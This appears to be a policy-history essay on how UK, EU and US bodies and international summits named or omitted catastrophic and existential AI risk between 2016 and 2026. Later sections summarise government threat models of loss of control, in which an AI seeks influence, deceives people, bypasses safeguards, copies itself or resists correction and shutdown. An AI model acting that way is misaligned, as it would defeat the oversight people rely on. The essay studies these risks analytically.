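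The first panel of witnesses, which included academics, a research funder and the director of a robotics centre, was dismissive. Rob Buckingham, the robotics director, thought the "sci-fi route" would distract MPs from jobs and growth. Nick Jennings, from a Royal Society working group on machine learning, predicted that such a system would not trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime. When Stringer pressed the panel about the more distant future, Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK replied that good regulation would prevent those scenarios. Blackwood closed the session by turning the discussion away from what she called "the apocalyptic abyss".

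Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, who spoke next, told MPs that across several surveys the average AI expert gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance in the 2020s. He said experts might be too optimistic about their own field but knew it better than outsiders did. He recommended that legislators check that the rules they were already making would still work if AI improved radically. He did not ask for a law on superintelligence, because it was too early for definitive answers. The institute summarised his evidence as a warning against assuming a clear upper limit on what AI could do.

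Blackwood asked whether it was too early even for research on how to check such systems. Cotton-Barratt replied that it would be for most technologies, since safety research is easier once there is something to test. He made an exception for AI because its effects might be so large.

The committee also received written evidence from Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he reminded MPs that Alan Turing had expected machines to take control at some stage. He warned against leaving the issue to another generation because it seemed too much like science fiction or less pressing than other issues. He recommended a standing body under the government's chief scientific adviser. He wrote that it should focus explicitly on the long term, because short-term concerns would otherwise always push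 long-term ones aside.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report quoted one warning about highly intelligent machines, from Stephen Hawking and colleagues, and noted that some of AI's more transformational effects might be decades away. It used the institutes' evidence mostly for other purposes, quoting Cotton-Barratt on transparency and privacy and citing Price in a footnote to the statement that general AI did not yet exist. It also named the Oxford and Cambridge centres as examples of Britain's intellectual leadership.

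The institutes had jointly suggested a commission like Baroness Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF. MPs accepted much of this proposal and recommended a standing commission to study the social, ethical and legal implications of recent and possible future advances in AI. But they left out the danger that had prompted the proposal, and they did not give the commission the explicit long-term focus that Price considered essential.

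### Legal remit

There are five plausible explanations for these omissions. One is that the danger was outside each body's remit. This fits the European Parliament best, because members were requesting a law on civil liability and wrote that it was appropriate to start there "in view of the stage reached" in the technology. Liability law is also of little use against extinction, because no one would survive to bring a claim. But Delvaux's draft had the same purpose and included the danger, and members kept recitals on subjects well beyond liability, such as the concentration of wealth. The remit explains why they made no detailed proposals about human survival, but it doesn't explain why they deleted a clause that mentioned the danger without proposing anything.

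The explanation hardly applies to Washington or London. The American subcommittee's job was to give technical and policy advice on AI, and its members included the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Security Council. The Commons committee invited evidence on social, legal and ethical issues and set no limit on how far ahead witnesses could look.

### Association with science fiction

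Fiction clearly influenced the British hearing, where MPs mentioned at least four films. The first panel discussed at some length how to test systems that learn, but when Stringer asked about AI getting out of control, its members mostly answered that *Terminator* was a long way off. A witness who took the danger seriously risked looking foolish. In Washington, several respondents used the comparison with fiction to dismiss the danger, and the council repeated the comparison in passing.

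However, the drafters also had serious versions of the argument. Soares and Price had both explicitly distinguished their concerns from science fiction, so anyone who read their submissions could have made the same distinction. The European record fits this explanation worst. The committee cut the sentence about survival but kept the references to Frankenstein's monster, the Golem and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. If members had been embarrassed by science fiction, they would probably have cut those references first.

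### Lack of measurable evidence

The American council could cite deaths per mile as evidence on road safety and an investigation of software used in courts as evidence of bias, but it had only arguments and opinion surveys about superintelligence. Officials who must justify their priorities will naturally prefer risks backed by figures, and Hagemann wanted them to make that preference a rule.

This rule has a serious flaw. A technology that doesn't exist yet has no accident record, so the rule would exclude any unprecedented disaster until it had happened. The drafters also applied it inconsistently. The White House printed job-loss estimates that ranged from 9 to 47 percent, and the European Parliament listed emotional attachment to robots without any figures. Voss's amendment is especially hard to explain by this rule, because it kept the unproven prediction that AI could surpass people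 within a few decades and removed only the possible consequences.

### Expected timing

Timing is the explanation with the widest support in the texts, since all three bodies placed human-level AI far in the future. It is incomplete, though, because a distant date justifies leaving out a risk only if preparation can safely wait. Governments plan for pensions and nuclear waste over many decades, and Cotton-Barratt told MPs that AI deserved attention even if its largest effects were decades away. Delvaux's own amendment moved superintelligence from "a few decades" to the long term but kept the threat to survival, so she evidently saw no conflict between the two.

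The American forecast runs until October 2036, so it cannot be finally judged yet, but by December 2026 it looked far too confident. One broad method, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, had produced models that write software, prove new mathematical theorems and handle many tasks they were not specifically trained for. The researchers the council consulted had named that kind of unification and transfer as signs that general AI was approaching. Their other example, a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person, did not yet exist. The survey in Holdren and Smith's report was a reason to choose a weaker phrase than "very unlikely", even though they could not have known how fast the field would move.

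### The same-policy argument

Only the American council argued that policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were right, so that argument cannot explain why the British and Europeans left out catastrophic risk. It was a reasonable reading of the submissions in Washington. Bostrom's institute, MIRI, Google and the AAAI all supported research on making AI safe. An official could have funded that work and passed no new laws whether they believed Bostrom or the Chamber of Commerce.

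The argument is weaker on how much a government should do. A government that thought extinction was a real possibility would probably spend more on the research, start sooner, and give some office the job of thinking about the risk. Price wanted such an office because he expected urgent business to crowd out the long term. The argument also does not justify leaving the danger without its own category, since the council could have listed it beside bias and road safety and said that it needed no separate policy yet.

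It also holds only as long as every useful measure makes sense on both views. For example, a limit on who may train the most capable systems is hard to justify unless the danger is real. MIRI's sample of the 2016 submissions contained no request for such a limit.

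## Strategies and ethics guidance, 2018 to early 2023

Between 2018 and early 2023, officials in Brussels and Washington set out their thinking on AI mainly in strategies, ethical principles and voluntary frameworks. They widened the range of risks to include many harms to people's rights, such as mass surveillance, manipulation and the scoring of citizens by the state. They also mentioned much larger dangers, though usually briefly and without corresponding recommendations.

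A company can endorse a guideline and then ignore it, so people who would fight over a law will often accept the same words in non-binding guidance. Guidance is therefore good evidence of which harms officials could agree to name, but poor evidence of which they would have enforced rules against. When a group cannot agree to name a harm even in guidance, as happened in Brussels in 2019, its members probably disagree about something basic.

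### The Commission's strategy and its expert group

In April 2018, the European Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a communication that aimed to raise investment, prepare for social and economic change, and provide a suitable legal and ethical framework. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group that worked on the ethical part, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission wanted to check whether existing laws protected individuals well enough and to ensure that AI did not develop at the expense of fundamental rights.

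This starting point influenced the list of harms. Drafters who work from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights will look for threats to what it protects, including dignity, privacy, equality and voting. The charter also protects each person's right to life, but it has no article on the survival of humanity.

The Commission appointed 52 experts in June 2018 and gave them nine months to write the guidelines. They released a draft that December and the final text on 8 April 2019. More than 500 comments arrived in between, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a web page that summarises the result. In the final text, the experts said trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements:

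- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Most of these were already in the European Parliament's 2017 resolution. The larger additions came in a separate list of concerns in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The list had four items: identifying people without their consent, for example by face recognition; covert AI, meaning machines that people mistake for humans; citizen scoring; and autonomous weapons, which the Parliament had left out in 2017. On citizen scoring, the experts accepted that schools and driving-licence authorities already score people for narrow purposes, but they objected to a public authority rating everyone's "moral personality".

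Better engineering would not solve most of these problems. Making face recognition more accurate, for example, also makes it more useful for mass surveillance. The earlier lists had concentrated on systems that crash, discriminate or behave unpredictably, but the experts were now also worried about governments and companies misusing systems that worked as intended.

### Red lines and longer-term concerns

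The experts had first planned to rule out some uses. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes an earlier leaked draft with a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". By December, the experts had renamed the section "Critical concerns raised by AI" and added a note that they disagreed about how far each item was a concern.

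The last item on the December list was "Potential longer-term concerns". The experts gave three examples: AI with conscious experience, AI that forms and acts on its own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The third resembles the intelligence explosion that American officials had described in 2016. In a footnote, the Europeans were more specific about how it could go wrong, warning that human values might not survive each redesign even if the original designers had carefully built them in.

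In the draft, the experts argued for including such remote possibilities because their probability might be very low but the harm very high, so governments should spend money on reducing the uncertainty. They also mentioned "black swans", events so rare that scientists cannot calculate their probability. These two points fit together poorly, because nobody can be confident that a disaster is very unlikely if its probability cannot be calculated.

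| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for the worst uses | Critical concerns | Critical concerns |
| Uses listed | Identification, covert AI, citizen scoring, autonomous weapons | The same four, reworded |
| Conflicts between principles | No set method; return to basic rights and values | Weigh and document trade-offs, but treat some rights as absolute |
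| Longer-term concerns | Own subsection, marked "highly controversial" | Own subsection, shorter |
| Examples of those concerns | In the main text, with a footnote on each | In one footnote, which adds that many consider them unrealistic |
| Recommended response | Invest in reducing uncertainty | Reassess the topics regularly |

The red lines were therefore softened mostly before the public saw a draft, while the main cuts to the longer-term concerns came after the consultation.

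### Metzinger's account and the replies

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, blamed industry for much of this. In *No red lines*, he told the journalists Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining the red lines. They held workshops and drew up a list that included citizen scoring and research on autonomous weapons. Industry representatives then pushed to remove the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the whole document.

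Metzinger called this "ethics washing", which he defined in slides for an event at the European Parliament as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019). He also criticised the guidelines as short-sighted and listed general AI and artificial consciousness among the issues they left unsolved. In an op-ed written when the guidelines came out, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

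A second member, Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, supported his account of the red lines. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Companies held 23 of the 52 seats, or 26 including lobby groups, and only four members were specialists in ethics.

Smuha's article, in effect a reply, points out that the group adopted its documents by consensus, so no interest group could impose its views on the others. All the members signed the guidelines, and none used their right to add a dissenting opinion. This defence is weaker than it seems. Metzinger's signature shows only that he preferred this text to none, and a consensus rule that stops industry from outvoting everyone else also lets any determined faction hold up a text until the others drop a phrase.

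The final text describes some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, although Metzinger complained that it no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. It also says that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged in his slides that such cases could arise. He still had a point, because readers must work out for themselves whether a particular use is forbidden.

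Industry pressure explains how the group handled the longer-term concerns much less well. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw from the group if those concerns stayed in the document. Smuha likewise writes that opinions on general AI often did not divide by interest group. Members argued about general AI until the last hour of their last meeting, and the public comments were just as divided.

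According to Smuha, most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents were real examples of such risks. Some of the European experts thought these scenarios too unrealistic to name at all, even in a document with no legal force. The American council had instead held in 2016 that policy should be much the same whether or not such risks were real.

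A short version of the section on long-term risks survived, though readers would have learned little from it, so Klöver and Fanta exaggerate when they write that the section "disappeared completely". The mathematician Olle Häggström had helped Metzinger with passages that the group did not use. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his complaint that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

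Smuha disputes the charge of ethics washing. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, she argues, so critics who wanted rules should have complained to the Commission. She also notes that the same experts called on the Commission in June 2019 to explore binding rules on their critical concerns. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban social scoring. The ethics work therefore did not replace regulation in Europe, though it may have delayed it. Klöver and Fanta report that the experts stopped discussing laws in November 2018 because they feared missing the deadline for the guidelines.

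### The 2020 White Paper

The Commission moved closer to legislation in February 2020 with a white paper, *On Artificial Intelligence*. The paper divided harms into material ones, such as death, injury and property damage, and immaterial ones, such as loss of privacy, limits on free expression and discrimination in hiring. This gave rights the same formal standing as safety in the Commission's plans.

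The white paper also proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and a test for identifying them. A system would normally qualify as high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health care or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment software would not qualify, even though it is used in health care, because a scheduling error seldom endangers anyone. The Commission would treat recruitment and remote biometric identification as high-risk in any sector.

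Regulators can apply such a test fairly easily, but it works badly for harms that build up across many sectors. Suppose a video service recommends slightly more extreme material to millions of people. No single recommendation does much damage, and entertainment is unlikely to be classed as a high-risk sector, so the service would probably escape the requirements even if it made a country's politics more violent. The scheme also omitted the longer-term concerns.

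Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist from the expert group, criticised the white paper that spring in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They thought its division into high and low risk was too coarse and could let harmful systems through, and they accused the Commission of not listening to its own experts. In a German version for Der Tagesspiegel, however, they welcomed the white paper's attention to climate change and natural resources.

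### Over-regulation as a risk in Washington

American officials started from a different worry, that the United States might lose its lead in AI. According to *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), the Trump administration at first said it had no intention of writing a national AI plan. It partly reversed this in February 2019 with an executive order centred on keeping that lead, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order had five principles: technical breakthroughs, standards and fewer barriers to testing, training for workers, public trust (including civil liberties and privacy), and an international environment that favoured American companies.

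The White House budget office applied this thinking to regulation in a November 2020 memo to federal agencies. The memo's ten principles covered the usual concerns, including fairness, transparency, safety and public participation, but it also treated over-regulation as a risk. The office told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an "impossibly high standard", and to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace.

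Comparing an AI system's error rate with that of people doing the same task is often sensible. If a program misses 3 percent of tumours on scans and doctors miss 5 percent, a regulator who bans the program because it makes mistakes would leave patients worse off. But the method requires error rates to compare, and it offers little help with a new kind of disaster.

The budget office's 2020 memo avoided that difficulty by covering only "narrow" AI. It excluded general AI, including systems that might improve their own abilities beyond human level, as more theoretical. By contrast, the National Science and Technology Council had described and argued about the danger of such systems in 2016.

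The memo probably mattered more to officials than the European guidelines did, though it did not bind companies. The budget office reviews major federal rules before agencies can issue them, so an agency that ignored the memo might have to defend its rule to the people who wrote the memo.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress dealt with military and intelligence matters separately. In a 2019 defence law, it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission mainly argued for spending enough to stay ahead of other countries, above all China.

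In its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave a list of threats unlike anything in the ethics guidelines. It warned that hostile states or groups could use AI to spread disinformation, collect data on individual Americans, speed up cyberattacks and interfere with other AI systems. It also warned that AI could help someone engineer a more lethal pathogen, or one that targets people with particular genes. The White House's 2016 report had no category for such threats.

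The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but they wanted the United States to state clearly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

By 2021, an official American list of AI risks included harm on a very large scale, and officials did not have to accept the argument about superintelligence to include it. A deliberate attack with a pathogen requires a human enemy and a useful tool, which are familiar ideas to people who work on defence. However, the commission could only advise, and its members had reason to emphasise foreign threats because Congress had asked them about national security.

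### How Roberts and colleagues compared the two sides

Roberts and colleagues asked in 2021 whether the EU or the United States had the more ethically desirable vision of a society with AI. They followed up the 2017 comparison by Cath and colleagues by examining strategies, guidelines and the draft AI Act. They accepted that countries can legitimately have different aims, provided those aims rest on widely shared values such as democracy, privacy and human rights.

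They found the European vision more coherent. Since 2016, the EU had stopped treating AI as a part of robotics and had adopted transparency and accountability as principles, addressing two of the earlier criticisms. They thought US officials were so concerned to limit regulation that agencies had little incentive to write strict rules. The US government also promised to protect "American values" but defined them inconsistently. One official website included privacy among them, while the 2019 order listed privacy separately.

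Their criticism of the EU is more relevant to large-scale harm. They wrote that it had given "little consideration" to systemic risk, meaning AI's potential to cause wide disruption in society. (The term has a narrower meaning in the final AI Act.) Their example was recommendation software. The draft law was meant to stop such systems from manipulating individuals, but it did not address the possibility that they could polarise public debate as a whole. A law built around individual rights can easily fail to cover this kind of harm, because no individual has lost a right that a court could restore.

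Floridi co-wrote the comparison and was also a member of the expert group whose guidelines it discusses. He was one of the two members who reportedly threatened to leave over the longer-term concerns. His involvement is a reason not to treat the article's omission of extinction as an independent judgement, though his involvement arguably makes the criticism of the EU more credible, since he was partly criticising work that he had signed.

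Roberts and colleagues also provide some evidence that naming a harm does not necessarily prevent it. While federal officials were publishing principles, San Francisco stopped its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and Portland banned private companies from using it. Even binding rules can have a limited effect. In a 2019 survey cited by Roberts and colleagues, more than half of small companies were not complying with the EU's data protection law.

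### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House changed its emphasis after Joe Biden became president in January 2021. In October 2022, its science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out five principles for automated systems: safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the option of dealing with a human instead.

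The office illustrated these principles with actual cases. In one, a lender's software took account of where applicants had studied and tended to quote higher prices for refinancing student loans to people who had attended historically Black colleges, even after researchers allowed for other factors that affect credit. The blueprint covered any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. This definition is broad enough to include simple software, but it focuses on people whom a system treats badly rather than on what the most capable models might be able to do.

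Under the first principle, developers should be willing to cancel or withdraw a system that proves unsafe. But the office stated that the blueprint was non-binding and was not government policy. Two years earlier, under the previous administration, the White House had warned agencies against over-regulation. The two lists differed mainly because the administration had changed, since the technology for hiring, lending and policing had changed much less.

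### NIST's framework, step by step

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Congress had ordered the work, but companies could choose whether to use it. NIST received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, so the framework is a fairly good guide to what a wide range of American companies, academics and campaigners could accept. NIST had published two drafts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so most of the content predates the public excitement about chatbots.

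NIST began with the usual definition of risk, then sorted possible harms by who or what suffers them:

| Harm to | Examples |
|---|---|
| People | Lost rights or income for an individual, discrimination against a group, damage to democratic participation |
| Organisations | Disrupted operations, security breaches, financial loss, damaged reputation |
| Ecosystems | Damage to the global financial system, supply chains, natural resources or the planet |

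"Ecosystem" here includes any set of things that depend on each other, such as banks that lend to one another. NIST therefore included societal-scale harm in two of its three groups. Under the EU's white paper, by contrast, harm to the financial system would have counted only if officials had chosen finance as a high-risk sector.

Next, NIST described seven traits of trustworthy AI. A system should be:

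- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Validity and reliability come first because the other traits depend on them. A medical program that gives wrong answers doesn't help a patient, even if it explains them clearly. NIST acknowledged that the traits can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when there is little data.

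The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank with a new lending model would first govern by deciding who is responsible for it and who can stop it. Its staff would then map the risks by writing down what the model is for, who it will affect and how it might harm them. They would measure those risks, perhaps by comparing how often the model wrongly rejects applicants from different groups. Finally, they would manage the risks by correcting the model, accepting the remaining risk or withdrawing the system. The bank would repeat the process as its customers and data changed.

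NIST did not tell organisations how much risk to accept, but its guidance on prioritising risks set one limit. Development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed" if a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, such as when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present".

The third example goes further than the other two because a risk can be present long before any harm is imminent. It applies to development as well as deployment, so a developer could have to stop before releasing anything. Taken literally, this was a stronger instruction than the European guidelines gave on longer-term concerns, for which they recommended only regular reassessment.

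NIST did not define "catastrophic", give an example or say how likely a disaster had to be before the risk counted as present. This left developers to judge their own systems, and nobody was responsible for checking. A company that believed its model might help to make a weapon and a company that thought such fears absurd could both claim to follow the framework. Perhaps so many organisations could accept the wording because each could interpret it differently.

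Raman and colleagues report that 16 AI companies committed in May 2024 to define the point at which a severe risk from their models would become intolerable. This was developers' first collective promise to fill the gap in this part of the framework. In 2025, the White House called for changes to other parts.

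## UK risk papers and international assessments, 2021 to 2026

From 2021, the British government took up the subject that the White House budget office had excluded and the European experts had reduced to a footnote, mostly through assessments. In these, officials or outside experts collect the views of specialists, often with a notice that the result is not policy. A government can include an alarming possibility in an assessment without committing to act on it, so a new category is evidence of what experts thought, not of what ministers planned to do.

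### A sentence in the National AI Strategy

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, deals mainly with investment, skills and growth. Near the end of its chapter on governance, ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". A non-aligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Nate Soares had described this danger to the White House in 2016, and British MPs had heard a version of it that year.

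Ministers then turned to dangers they thought needed attention "here and now", including deepfakes, disinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Two of the chapter's ten actions concern larger risks: the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, and officials would work with the security services, the military and leading researchers to learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

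The first action went some way towards the standing body that Huw Price had asked for in 2016. But the Office for AI also had to deliver the rest of the strategy, so long-term risk had to compete with more urgent business, as Price had feared. Neither action had a deadline. The sentence is still important because ministers published it 14 months before ChatGPT came out, so the excitement over chatbots cannot explain it.

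### The white paper and Downing Street

In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from March of that year, ministers said they did not intend to introduce new legislation at first. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles, such as safety and fairness, to the uses of AI in their own sectors. Six invented examples illustrate the risks they had in mind:

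| Value at risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Someone uses AI to make a fake pornographic video of a real person |
| Safety | A chatbot recommends a dangerous activity it found online |
| Fairness | A tool for assessing borrowers offers worse terms because of race or gender |
| Privacy and agency | Devices in the home record conversations |
| Societal wellbeing | Disinformation weakens trust in democratic institutions |
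| Security | Hackers with little skill use AI to run cyberattacks |

None of these involves mass death. Existential risk appears much later, in a box about how the government would organise its own work. Officials planned a central team to keep a register of AI risks across the economy and monitor "high impact but low probability" risks. Their two examples of such risks were existential risks from general AI and biological risks from AI.

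There was an administrative reason to put extinction risk there, because the white paper left most harms to whichever regulator already covered the sector, and no regulator covers human extinction. But ministers also wrote that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. This is reasonable for a lending tool, because a regulator can wait for complaints and then order changes. The white paper does not explain how the same approach could apply to extinction, which cannot be corrected afterwards.

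Two months later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This was Downing Street's first public use of such language about AI. The government's white paper had already named existential risk in a box on risk registers, but a prime minister's statement reaches far more people. Because the statement was joint, it does not show whether the government or the companies wanted the phrase.

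### The National Risk Register

In August 2023, the Cabinet Office added AI to the National Risk Register, the government's public list of the emergencies it prepares for. The register separated acute risks, which are events such as a pandemic or a terrorist attack, from chronic risks, which are slower pressures such as climate change and the spread of drug-resistant infections. Officials plotted acute risks on a grid by estimated likelihood and damage, but did not plot chronic risks.

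Officials listed AI as a chronic risk. The short entry mentioned harmful disinformation and a possible loss of economic competitiveness, but not extinction or loss of control. British newspapers reported that the government had officially classed AI as a security threat for the first time, which made the entry sound more consequential than it was. The entry had no risk score, so it was of little use to emergency planners, who use the scores to decide what to rehearse and stockpile.

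The chronic label suits gradual harms such as the decay of public trust, but not a sudden attack. Officials could reply that the register already scored pandemics and cyberattacks as acute risks, whatever their cause, so those entries might already cover an AI-assisted attack. In 2025, the government moved chronic risks into a separate publication.

### Three frontier AI papers with three different lists

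In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the government published a discussion paper and two annexes on frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The papers were its most alarming account of AI so far. In a speech to launch them, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak committed to "being honest with people about the risks" (UK government, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*). He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

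| Paper | Main basis | Looks ahead to | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | Published research | No fixed date | Societal harms, misuse, loss of control |
| Annex A | Research and talks with more than 50 experts | 2030 | Eight, from new abilities for malicious people to public fears that delay AI's benefits |
| Annex B | Sources that include intelligence assessments | 2025 | Digital, political and societal, physical |

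The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* covers three societal harms: a degraded information environment, disruption to jobs, and bias. Under misuse, it covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and deliberate disinformation. It also names an "overarching risk" that people might lose trust in AI and so miss its benefits. The White House budget office had similarly treated over-regulation as a risk in 2020. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent a policy position.

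The discussion paper's third heading, loss of control, had no equivalent in the white paper's examples. Officials described two ways it could happen. In the first, people gradually hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better than they are, until taking control back becomes too difficult. For example, an electricity company might let software balance its network, then lay off the engineers who knew how to do it by hand. This could happen even if the software had no aims of its own. In the second, an AI system acts to increase its influence. That would require both a tendency to do this and the ability to succeed despite people's efforts to stop it.

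Officials saw early signs of the second requirement in AI systems' ability to manipulate people, attack computers and copy themselves without help, but judged these abilities too weak to pose a significant risk at the time. As evidence of manipulation, they cited a user of a companion chatbot who claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". The British paper treated emotional attachment to machines as something an AI system might exploit, whereas the European Parliament had listed it in 2017 as a threat to dignity in care.

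They also cited an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one side. In a later survey, the participants agreed with that side considerably more often. The study shows that AI can shift opinions without people asking it to. It is weak evidence about loss of control, because the researchers chose which side the model favoured and the model had no plan to benefit from the shift.

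The authors of the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* did not list loss of control at all. They excluded military risks and looked only about 18 months ahead, when they expected AI to amplify existing threats more than create new ones. They listed six main risks:

- cyberattacks
- new weaknesses in systems that rely on AI
- the erosion of trust in information
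- political influence
- insecure use of AI in critical services
- instructions for weapons, including chemical, biological and radiological ones

The annex left out the most speculative risk because officials had asked a narrower question than in the discussion paper, not because the government had changed its mind.

### How Annex A handled existential risk

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, by the UK Government Office for Science, addresses human extinction more directly than the other British papers. It is marked "Not a statement of government policy". The paper found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled, but added that many experts saw this as "highly unlikely".

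Ryan Hagemann had objected in 2016 that nobody had quantified the risk. The science office treated the same uncertainty as a reason to keep the risk on the list. Neither approach provides a probability. There are many disasters that scientists cannot completely rule out, so ministers learn little from being told only that this is one of them.

The annex is more useful on how a disaster might happen. Its authors set out three routes:

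- **Misalignment:** a highly capable system pursues a goal in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or being switched off.
- **Single point of failure:** one company pulls so far ahead that its model comes to control several vital systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance:** people give AI more and more control over systems they no longer fully understand, until they cannot do without it.

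Every route requires AI to have some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance, and then requires every safeguard to fail. A sceptic could dispute either step. The second and third routes do not require a machine to have hostile aims, so the usual objection about *Terminator* does not apply to them.

Annex A says many experts consider an existential disaster "highly unlikely". Annex B includes the scale that British intelligence analysts use to put words to probabilities, on which "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 percent and "remote chance" means 5 percent or less. If Annex A used the same scale, many experts would be putting the chance of disaster at one in ten or more. Annex A probably uses the phrase in its ordinary sense, because it elsewhere describes the same experts as seeing a "very low likelihood", but a minister who read both annexes together could easily have been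 confused.

Annex A also concluded that officials should ask what a model can do rather than when general AI will arrive, because a system that falls short of general AI could still be dangerous. In 2016 and 2017, all three early bodies had relied on general AI being far off. The experts the science office consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive. The office also warned that many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it.

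On policy, the science office partly repeated the American council's argument that the same measures make sense whether or not the fears are right. It wrote that work on today's risks would probably be good preparation for some future ones, and that neglecting present harms to focus on unpredictable ones would be inefficient. But it also listed, without recommending them, measures that someone who dismissed the danger would have little reason to want, such as requiring companies to report large training runs or install tripwires that shut down a model if it behaves in unintended ways.

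### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was the first international text in this group. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, affirmed the importance of human rights, fairness, privacy and other familiar concerns. They then stated that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

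The Bletchley Declaration does not mention extinction or existential risk. Its closest reference to loss of control is "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It says only that "catastrophic" harm is possible and leaves the term undefined, as NIST's framework had in January 2023. It also lets countries make their own "classifications and categorisations of risk". The signatories could therefore agree that the danger existed without agreeing on how likely it was or how their laws should treat it.

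| Summit | Wording on the largest risks | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe risks", with two kinds described | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | No catastrophic or severe category | More than 50 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
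| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | More than 80 countries and organisations, including all three |

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) brings together three texts that leaders and ministers agreed at Seoul. Ministers replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" but described the causes much more specifically. One was a model that meaningfully helps a non-state group trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people, bypassing safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

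This milder word was more useful because a laboratory can test whether a model helps a beginner with a step in making a nerve agent, but cannot test it for catastrophe. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the Seoul summit as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements (MLex, 2024).

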